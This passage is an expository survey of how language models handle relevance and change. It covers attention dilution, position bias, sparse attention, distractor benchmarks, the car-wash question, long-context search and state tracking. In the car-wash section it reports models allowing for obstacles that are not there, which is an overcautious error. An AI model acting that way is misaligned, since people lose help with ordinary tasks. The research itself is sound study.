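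If all attention scores are equal, each token averages itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of the first three tokens. After two layers, their shares are 61, 28 and 11 percent. The first token has the largest share because its information can reach the third position by three routes: directly, through the second token, or through the third token's own earlier average. The second token has two routes and the third has one. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), early tokens lie on exponentially more paths through a network than late ones, so the bias toward early tokens gets stronger with depth.

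A transformer also adds each token's old vector to the new blend through a residual connection. If the result is half old vector and half blend, the three tokens' shares after two layers become 32, 24 and 44 percent. The last token has the most influence and the middle one the least, although no token is more relevant than another.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add information about position. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) explains that common methods of doing this, such as rotary encoding, weaken the match between distant tokens and so favour recent ones. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the mask, the residual connections and the position information in one theory. The theory's predictions of how much each position influences the output had about 85 percent less error than those of two simpler theories across 30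 combinations of language model and dataset.

Training data can add to the bias. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) quotes Xinyi Wu, who led a study of the mask's effects, as saying that early and late words are often more important in a sentence. A network can learn this pattern from ordinary writing, where it holds, but relying on it is harmful when someone pastes in 50 documents in no particular order. The bias also varies by task. When Pasten and colleagues replaced digits in their row of zeros, replacements near the end had the most effect and those near the beginning had almost none.

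Researchers can partly correct this position bias. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* describes how Hsieh and colleagues estimated the part of the attention weights that depends only on position and subtracted it. Their models then made significantly better use of information in the middle of the input.

### Selecting before attending

Sparse attention reduces both the cost and the dilution by choosing a limited set of tokens first and applying attention only to those. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek added to an existing model. A small extra component, the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

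I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

The indexer has a few heads of its own, numbered j. Each has a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ, both computed from token t. The heads all share one key k, computed from token s. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it therefore attends to about one token in 64.

If the indexer selects the relevant token with its lead of 8, that token gets 59 percent of the weight among 2,048 tokens, instead of 3 percent among 100,000. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its total computation grows with the square of the length, but each score takes much less computation. The design resembles MAC/FAC, the two-stage model of analogy.

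DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate full attention. In a short first stage, it kept the rest of the model fixed and trained the indexer to predict the combined weight that all the heads would give each token. In the second stage, it trained the whole model on about 944 billion tokens, with attention limited to the tokens the indexer selected. DeepSeek found no substantial loss in performance compared with the previous model on short or long tasks, and the new model scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long texts.

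A perfect imitation would lose very little. Any token with more than 1/2,048 of the combined weight, about 0.05 percent, is certain to be among the top 2,048. But the way the indexer learns leaves some gaps:

- Its target is the attention of the original model, so it learns to find what that model attended to, and will tend to overlook what that model overlooked.
- In the second stage, training compares the indexer with full attention only on the tokens that the indexer selected. If it leaves out a relevant token, nothing in that comparison corrects the mistake.
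- All heads have to share one selection, as *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025) points out. A token that matters moderately to a single head can lose its place to tokens that matter a little to many.
- Some questions depend on more than 2,048 tokens. To count how often a long contract mentions a supplier, a model may need small amounts of information from everywhere.

Combining heads can also cause problems in other sparse designs. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that if a model averages softmax weights over several heads before selecting, the averages are diluted again, which can make the selection noisy.

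A token that the indexer leaves out stays in memory. The model makes a new selection for each token it writes, so it can still select the mention of the wedding a few words later, but only if those words make the match clearer.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which 21 of the 41 layers with access to the whole context use an indexer to select 512 entries, and the other 20 use a version of the context compressed 128 to 1. The paper also tests a method in which the model specifies which parts of the context it needs, so that the indexer can skip the rest. The method reduced the number of positions scanned at each step to 46 percent of the usual number.

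### What a weight doesn't prove

In a large transformer, a high attention weight can be very weak evidence of which information the model used. Bahdanau and colleagues did read attention weights as a record of relevance in their translations, where the weights mostly linked each French word with its English counterpart.

A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If the value of "telephone" in the worked example were (0, 0), its weight of 0.844 would add nothing to "line". A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it, so in practice the head then puts its weight on an "attention sink", a token whose value does little harm. The sink is often the marker at the start of the text or the first line break. Oskin found that about 60 percent of all the attention weight in Mistral-7B went to sinks.

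Later layers can also fail to use what a head has found. When Gollapudi and colleagues gave their model 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer they examined ranked the right document first for 33 percent of the questions, but the model named that document for only 19 percent.

A low weight doesn't mean that a token was unimportant either. In the example of Anna's wedding, the query about Paul could give all its weight to "wedding" and none to "daughter", even though "wedding" matched because information from "daughter" had already reached it through "Anna".

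To find out whether information affected a model's output, researchers have to change the information and observe the result. Millière and Buckner point out that reading information from a model's internal states can show that it is present, but not that the model uses it. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the right verb form, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

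Anyone can do a simple version of this by deleting the sentence about the wedding and asking the model again whether to phone Paul. If the answer changes, the sentence mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the context may mention the wedding somewhere else.

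## How well do language models ignore irrelevant information?

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested language models on the frame problem with a single prompt. The model plays a city guide and is given ten facts about the city, including that trains are running late, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and the mimosa is in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the late trains now matter even if they didn't for the trip to the library.

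Oka gave this prompt to 13 models, five times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers on six criteria worth 10 points each. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

The grading is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain the order of the top four. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the rest, no person checked its scores, and criteria such as the clarity of the explanation have little to do with relevance. All four models are also old now.

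The prompt is much easier than Dennett's fable. R2D1 got stuck because it had thousands of implications to label, and it could easily have labelled ten. The model is also told that some of the facts matter and asked which ones, whereas nobody asked R1 whether there was anything else on the wagon. A closer equivalent would be a prompt in which a visitor only asks the way to the library on a day when it is closed.

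A model can misjudge relevance by using a distractor, wasting effort on one, or missing a fact that matters. Oka's scores combine these failures, so distinguishing them requires other tests.

### One sentence too many

A language model is distracted when an irrelevant sentence in a problem changes its answer from right to wrong. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age now. The answer is 24, even if the problem also mentions that, twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

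Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95 percent of the original problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 72.4 percent when an irrelevant sentence was added. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The answer is $48. The altered version adds that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model took ten months to be how often Maria buys soap, made another mistake, and answered $960. Accuracy was 63.1 percent when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7 percent when it was unrelated.

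Shi and colleagues also report that Codex solved every version of only 6 percent of the problems. This figure makes its performance sound worse than it was, because they tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got each version right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right for only 13 percent of the problems.

Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1 percent. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children, and even some adults, significantly worse at solving problems. But nobody gave these 100 problems to people, so it is unclear how Codex would have compared.

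*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made the distractors more tempting by adding clauses that seem to call for a calculation but don't. For example, a problem about counting apples might mention that five of them are rather small, and a model might subtract five. The score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell by more than 65 percent, and even that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell significantly. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't make up for the drop. The paper concludes that models tend to turn statements into operations without truly understanding them.

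There is another possible explanation, which is that any extra text or any extra number throws a model off. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing three kinds of added clause. In the apple problem, they might be:

- Five of the apples are rather small.
- The orchard is on Route 5.
- The orchard is on a quiet road.

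Clauses of the last kind made no measurable difference. A number in a harmless setting, like the route number, lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and 7 when they answered directly. Clauses like the one about small apples lowered it by about 10 points either way. Much of the loss therefore came from how the models interpreted the clause, and the length of the text wasn't the problem. This supports the conclusion of *GSM-Symbolic*, although the effect was smaller than Phi-3-mini's steep drop suggested.

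Models can learn to resist distraction by irrelevant clauses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs, which let them control exactly how many distractors each problem contained. The distractors led models to choose the wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

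### Distractors that compete

Adding irrelevant information does little harm to many current models, even small ones. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most models were still reliable with 32 of these rules, and several, including the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, made no errors with 128. Exceptions included a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell to 65 percent with 64.

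Information is harder to ignore when it could plausibly be the answer. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) put a target problem among distractors of the same type and asked five small open models to solve only the target. The distractors did no harm in problems about chains of events, because the names in the question identified the right chain. They did more harm in analogy problems, where the model had to infer a hidden rule from examples and each distractor contained examples of a different rule.

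These models were better at ignoring irrelevant information than at connecting relevant information, since their accuracy fell most after changes that added no information. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences of all the arithmetic problems together, the model had to work out which ones belonged to the target problem, and its accuracy on that problem fell from 89.5 to 55.1 percent. Shuffling only within each problem lowered accuracy to 76.3 percent, so part of the difficulty was following steps in the wrong order. In the chains of events, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 54.4 percent when the model had to infer one missing link.

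The design comes from cognitive load theory, which psychologists use to explain why people do worse on a problem when it is badly presented. In one test, which resembles a classic laboratory task for people, the models had to keep a sequence of three words in memory while they solved a problem. Their accuracy on analogies fell from 45.0 to 38.5 percent, but their accuracy on arithmetic did not fall. No people took the test, so it supports only a loose parallel between models and people.

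Larger models are also vulnerable. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and 48.0 with text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average falls less, from 80.2 to 57.0.

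The drop varied widely by task. The lookalike texts lowered Gemini's score on competition mathematics from 87.7 to 83.2, but on questions that require combining several documents, they lowered it from 84.0 to 33.0. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so the model can disregard the other text. When the answer has to come from documents, the model may treat a lookalike as one of the sources.

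### Wasted effort

Most of these tests score only the final answer, so they can't detect R1D1's mistake. Without a bomb about to go off, R1D1 could have kept proving irrelevant facts about the wheels and still scored full marks by eventually giving the right answer.

Lee and colleagues found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote while reasoning and the less accurate they were. When distractors were present, longer reasoning was also associated with more errors. This suggests that giving a model more time to think is not enough to keep irrelevant information from distracting it. It doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it works on harder problems.

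Models that could use a search tool and a calculator did better than the same models without tools when the input was clean, but worse when it contained distractors. Lee and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly called their tools because of a misleading text and so collected even more irrelevant information.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ignore irrelevant information. Its average score with lookalike texts was 24.6 before training. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with distractors, and only a little from the added reward.

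### The car wash

R1 had information about the bomb but failed to use it. A question that spread online in February 2026 tests for the same mistake. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't mention this, so a model has to supply this fact itself, which Oka's guide never had to do. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, and that commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News connected this with the frame problem.

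A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has identified the relevant fact. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because driving usually seems the safer choice. To distinguish these explanations, they also ask about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. This person should walk, so a model that always recommends driving will get it wrong.

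They built 100 such pairs, in which changing a word or two reverses the right answer. In one pair, the object to be moved is either a couch or a lamp, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. They define selectivity as

S = P(cautious choice | it is needed) − P(cautious choice | it isn't needed)

The cautious choice is the one that allows for the unstated obstacle, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always makes the same choice gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Volunteers judged the same scenarios:

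| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most of the volunteers agreed. All ten models they tested erred more often by allowing for an obstacle that wasn't there than by missing a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real obstacle, but it allowed for one in nearly a fifth of the cases that had none.

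Another of their experiments explains how a model can have the relevant fact and still get the answer wrong. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred "drive" to "walk" as the distance to the car wash went from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for driving rose with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but was higher by a roughly constant amount. Distance should have made no difference, because the car had to be at the car wash. Yet six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car did influence these models, but a short distance could outweigh it.

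Adding irrelevant instructions to a prompt can also make a model less accurate. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a short prompt with instructions to reason in a fixed series of steps. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt from a commercial product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

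Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that resemble the car-wash question but describe tasks that can't succeed at all, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include plenty of numbers for planning the task. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and declined to work out a plan in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight of the models in under 30 percent. The models objected less often when a request contained more numbers.

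Wu and colleagues deliberately selected requests that a strong model had handled badly, so these figures don't indicate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Every request also contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would do very well. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the original car-wash question. This weakness also makes the reported remedies hard to judge. Wu and colleagues found that a better prompt greatly reduced the failures. But in the paired test, only one of twelve comparisons between prompts showed an improvement, and a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an unpaired test did not improve its selectivity.

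Wu and colleagues also found that many of the models failed despite having the relevant knowledge. When asked about the obstacle separately from the task, the models could often explain it. Some even mentioned it while working on the task. GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but went along with the request anyway in 44 percent of all cases.

Language models show a similar gap in school mathematics. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to around 98 percent of ordinary word problems. But o3 calculated an answer to 29 percent of the problems that made no sense.

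OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new model in September 2026, after all the car-wash studies. OpenAI describes Astra as better than earlier models at filling in routine gaps from context and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. The car-wash problem calls for these abilities, but it would take a paired test to tell whether the model has become more selective or just more careful.

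### Finding a fact in a million tokens

A model can also miss a fact in its input if enough other text surrounds it. *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence, a bias against information in the middle of a long input, which Liu and colleagues called "lost in the middle" in 2024. The bias grew as the input took up more of the model's capacity.

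Later tests made the search harder by adding near-copies of the target. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the model receives a long artificial conversation and has to reproduce one particular item from it, such as the second poem about tapirs. The conversation contains other poems about tapirs, so finding the word "tapir" isn't enough. The harder version has eight similar items.

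Scores on this version have risen very quickly. According to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 percent. OpenAI reports 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On inputs half as long, Astra scored 100 percent. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

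That seems right for this kind of search, in which the question specifies exactly what to look for. Searching is harder when each discovery determines what to look for next. GraphWalks, another test of long inputs, fills the context with a list of connections between points. One task is to find every point that leads directly to a given point. Another is to start from a point and follow the connections outwards for several steps. According to the blog Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own report, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first task with inputs of a million tokens, but 79.4 on the second. With 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the second task. Both tasks use the same kind of list, so the lower scores on the second come from having to chain the facts together.

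Even in GraphWalks, the model can recognise the next connection by the name of the point it has just reached. Anna's wedding would be harder to find, since a question about phoning Paul shares no words with it. Oskin's small models rarely found distant passages without a shared word. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the difficulty from Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The question was how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there.

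The ship's log records that nine people set sail and disappear one after another. In the last entry, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. Neither document mentions Dracula. The crew describe a tall, thin stranger on board, and a diary elsewhere in the novel describes the vampire in similar words. The newspaper report seems irrelevant to the question until one has read the log, and one needs the diary to connect the log to Dracula.

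All nine existing systems that Theologitis and colleagues tried failed to account for the deaths on the ship. One of them, MemAgent, reads the documents in order and keeps notes. It had dropped the deaths from its notes before it reached the passage that would have linked them to Dracula. The systems failed even though the novel is so well known that it was probably in the training data of their underlying models.

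Theologitis and colleagues based their own system on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. It summarises what each document contributes to the question, then summarises each document again using the summaries of all the others. In the second round, it identifies the corpse in the newspaper as the captain. The system then goes back to the documents to fill in a table of deaths, and it was the only one to find all 13 victims. It also beat the best of the nine other systems by 19.9 percentage points on a benchmark with questions about hundreds of documents, and by 8.4 points on another. Most of the other systems ran on the same mid-sized open model, so the comparison is mainly between methods, and stronger models might need less help.

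The method works because the system reconsiders seemingly irrelevant documents after it has learned more. However, it has to go through every document three times, including those that turn out not to matter. That is practical for a novel or a few hundred company reports, but R1 would have had to go over everything it knew three times before touching the wagon.

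## Do language models keep track of what changes and what stays the same?

Language models mostly keep track of what changes and what stays the same in short tests that describe everything relevant. They are less reliable about indirect effects and long chains of dependent changes, and they often fail to respond well to changes they didn't make.

Researchers usually test this by describing a starting state and a series of actions in words, then asking what holds afterwards. Suppose block A is on block B, blocks B and C are on the table, and someone moves A onto C. A block is clear if nothing is on it, and stable if it is both clear and on the table. A model might then have to answer these questions:

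- Is A on C? Yes, because the move changed this directly.
- Is B on the table? Yes. It was there before, and moving A made no difference.
- Is B clear? Yes, although nobody touched B. This is an indirect effect.
- Is B stable? Yes, because it has become clear. This is an indirect effect of an indirect effect.

The question about the table poses the frame problem that McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. Nobody gives the model a frame axiom for it, so the model has to apply the law of inertia without being told to.

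### Six kinds of question

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, asked such questions about eight small worlds from planning competitions, including stacks of blocks, delivery trucks and robots with grippers. The tests used series of 1, 10 or 19 actions. A logic program worked out the right answers, so the formal methods of the 1990s now provide the answer key. These are GPT-4o's scores when it had to write out an answer:

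| Kind of question | What it asks | After 1 action | After 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | What is true of one object? | 88% | 67% |
| State tracking | What is true of everything? | 73% | 76% |
| Action executability | Which actions are possible, or which is the first impossible one? | 27% | 42% |
| Effects of actions | What would one further action make true? | 83% | 77% |
| Numerical | How many objects, facts or actions fit a description? | 11% | 10% |
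| Composite | A combination of the above | 65% | 60% |

GPT-4o did best in the main test, averaging about 60 percent. Most of these figures are based on only about 50 questions, so small differences between them mean little. The numerical scores are also weak evidence about the frame problem, because models of that time were bad at counting in general.

Handa and colleagues also sorted the questions by type of fact. As the number of actions grew, accuracy held steady for facts that an action can change directly, such as which ball a gripper holds. It fell for indirect effects and for facts that no action can change, such as which places are connected. These results are suggestive, but they don't quite test inertia. The frame problem is mainly about facts that could have changed but didn't, such as a ball staying in the gripper, and the sorting groups these with facts that did change.

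In a separate test, Handa and colleagues added new indirect effects to the descriptions, up to four levels deep. Written answers counted as correct only if they listed every relevant fact. GPT-4o got none of them right, and o1-preview got 18.4 percent, or 7 of 38. On true-or-false versions, GPT-4o scored 81 percent after one action and 57 percent after 19, where guessing would give about 50. GPT-4o often left out the added effects, even though the prompt defined them. The researchers suspect that the original competition worlds were in its training data and that it was repeating their rules from memory.

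Training on similar questions raised a small Llama model's average score on questions about a single action from 22 to 61 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's. All these scores are somewhat uncertain because *ProRAC* later reported labelling errors, possibly systematic, in the benchmark.

### One action at a time

*ProRAC* uses a method close to STRIPS, but a language model updates the state. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. It then handles each action in a separate call, using the current state and a plain-English description of what each action requires and does. In each of these calls, it checks whether the action is possible and writes out the complete new state. In a final call, it compares the last state with the question.

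This method often did better than asking the model directly. In a transport world called Mystery, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the effects of actions from 52 to 100 percent, although an ordinary prompt with two worked examples raised it to 91. GPT-4o's accuracy on the complete state of a set of depots rose from 74 to 95 percent. But in a world where a robot moves around a grid, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80 to 53 percent, perhaps because the starting state contained a long list of connections. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also did worse with the method in many cases.

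*ProRAC* relates the remaining errors to three classical problems:

- Frame problem: the model changed facts about objects that the action had nothing to do with, or left facts alone that should have changed.
- Ramification problem: after moving a block to the table, the model recorded that this block was clear but overlooked that the block underneath had become clear too.
- Qualification problem: the model rejected a possible action because it overlooked that the conditions were met or made up extra ones.

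The comparison is a little loose, because McCarthy and Hayes's program got stuck on incomplete premises, whereas these prompts list the conditions and effects, and the model misapplies them. Copying unchanged facts is also trivial for STRIPS, but a language model can make a mistake each time it copies one. Tracking 50 facts through 19 actions takes 950 entries. If the model gets each entry right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole record has a 39 percent chance of being error-free.

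A model can even contradict the starting state in its prompt. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a test in which a model simulates a task-management program. The prompt listed a task as in progress, and a user then marked it as completed. The model should have confirmed the change, but it returned an "already completed" error. On the same example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that no such task existed. Knowledge of how such programs usually behave likely overrode the facts in the prompt, which is similar to the suspected cause of GPT-4o's error.

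### Repainting a chair and shuffling cups

Some kinds of change are harder to track than others, for reasons that have to do with the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a text that describes 10,000 changes passes through no more layers than one that describes ten. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of change by what they would look like in a computer program:

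- Writing once: x gets the value 4 and keeps it.
- Overwriting: x gets a new value, whatever it was before.
- Updating from itself: x becomes x + 5, wrapping around like the hours on a clock.
- Swapping: x and y exchange values.

Some changes overwrite the old state, as when someone repaints a chair. To know the chair's colour, the model only has to find the last time someone painted it, which a single attention operation can in principle do. In other changes, the new state depends on the old one, as when someone flips a switch. Here the model can count the flips and check whether the number is even, so their order doesn't matter.

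The order of swaps matters. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. If someone swaps cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up in the third position. In the opposite order, the same swaps leave it in the second. A transformer of fixed depth provably cannot follow arbitrary swaps among five or more objects in a single pass when the sequence can be any length. The proof assumes standard limits on numerical precision and that two classes of parallel computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most complexity theorists believe.

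The theorem rules out a network that works at every length, but a network could still succeed at ordinary lengths. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would reduce 1,024 swaps to one overall rearrangement in ten rounds.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to read its last note and apply one more swap. Each new token also gets a full pass through the layers, so the available computation grows with the amount of text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that establish that longer output can make up for limited depth. However, tracking 10,000 swaps this way requires 10,000 notes, any of which could be wrong.

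Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on writing once and overwriting in StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the theory. On self-updates and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by executing the assignments as a program, but only for changes that someone has written down as exactly as code.

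This is mostly good news for the frame problem, because the law of inertia requires only overwriting, which current models handle well. Changes whose result depends on the previous state are harder for them.

Some newer architectures keep a running memory and update it with each token. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a table of numbers S. With its settings at their simplest, storing a value v under a key k of length 1 changes the table like this:

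S_new = (I − kkᵀ) S_old + kvᵀ

The first term erases whatever the table held under k, and the second writes the new value. They are the matrix equivalents of the delete list and add list in STRIPS. Inertia is built in, because anything stored under a key at right angles to k does not change.

In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, small networks of this type trained on at most 256 assignments stayed accurate on up to 64,000 for every kind of change except swaps. Small transformers with the same training lost accuracy on longer sequences even when no variable ever changed value. A suitable architecture isn't enough, however, because a 7-billion-parameter model that combines both designs and was trained on ordinary text did no better than chance on swaps at any length.

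### Facts without a running record

A person following the blocks might picture the table and update the picture after each move. Tang and colleagues looked for something similar in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, two older open models. They gave the models texts describing seven boxes and some operations, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue the sentence.

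Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of boxes described in a text from CodeLlama's internal activity at the last word. The probes could tell whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy. But when they had to tell which box held each object, their accuracy was below 30 percent. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts from the text once it's clear which box matters, rather than keeping track of all the boxes throughout.

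This is a little like Reiter's regression, which also starts from the question and goes back to the facts. But regression works through the actions in order, and Tang and colleagues found no sign that the models do. The models seem to combine all the operations at once, which avoids updating facts that nobody asks about but causes errors when the order or the details matter.

Removal shows this most clearly. When a text mentions removing an object, the models mark the object itself as removed, and the mark makes them less likely to name it for any box. This usually gives the right answer if there is only one object of each kind. The team predicted from it that the models would fail in three unusual cases, and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared:

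| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text asks to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Losing track of the pill in Box 3 is a true frame error, because the action had nothing to do with that pill. When the researchers erased the mark from the model's activity, the missing pill reappeared in about three-quarters of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark had caused them.

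Both models had to answer without writing out steps, and larger current models may work differently. A running record is also possible for a transformer. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers could read the state of the board from a model trained on the game Othello.

### Changes that the agent didn't make

An agent can safely rely on the law of inertia only if it knows about everything that happens. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call a change that comes from nature or from another agent an "exogenous event". An agent could predict every effect of its own actions and still be wrong about a file because a colleague had edited it. Its notes can become outdated in the same way. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found this weakness in existing memory systems.

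*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent's beliefs can fail to match the world. In a missed transition, the agent doesn't notice that something has changed. In a false transition, the agent believes its command worked when it didn't.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a change partway through can ruin the agent's plan. For example, an agent is about to buy the cheapest flight when the prices change. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4 percent of the tasks. One common failure was carrying on with the old information. But agents also misjudged what had caused the disruption or didn't check that their new plan had worked, so the low score doesn't only reflect failures to notice the change.

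In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) separated these steps. They took computer tasks that an agent could already solve and changed something its solution relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72 percent of the loss on average across the models.

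The agents' step-by-step records suggest that they sometimes noticed a change but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80 percent of their attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5 percent, and Grok in only 47.1 percent. Weaker agents more often repeated what had just failed.

These changes were in place before the agent started, so they test its assumptions about what computers are normally like more than its memory of this particular computer. They are therefore closer to the qualification problem than to the frame problem. The researchers also kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary changes cause problems.

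In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), Wang, Lai and colleagues tested whether agents notice a change in how the world works. An agent repeatedly chooses how strongly to intervene, for example in a factory, based on several readings. It doesn't know the rule that links the readings to the best choice, but it can try made-up cases to learn it. Partway through, without warning, one reading stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third begins to have the opposite effect.

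On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and GPT-6 Luna 35. The six models that had learned something useful lost 27 points on average just after the change. Some loss is unavoidable because no agent can know about a silent change before it sees evidence of it, but none of the six had fully recovered by the end. In 36 percent of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66 percent.

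GPT-6 Sol did hardly any better when the rule stayed the same, so the rule change wasn't the only difficulty. Making the agents try more cases didn't help on average. They needed to choose more informative ones, for example by repeating an old case to see whether its result had changed.

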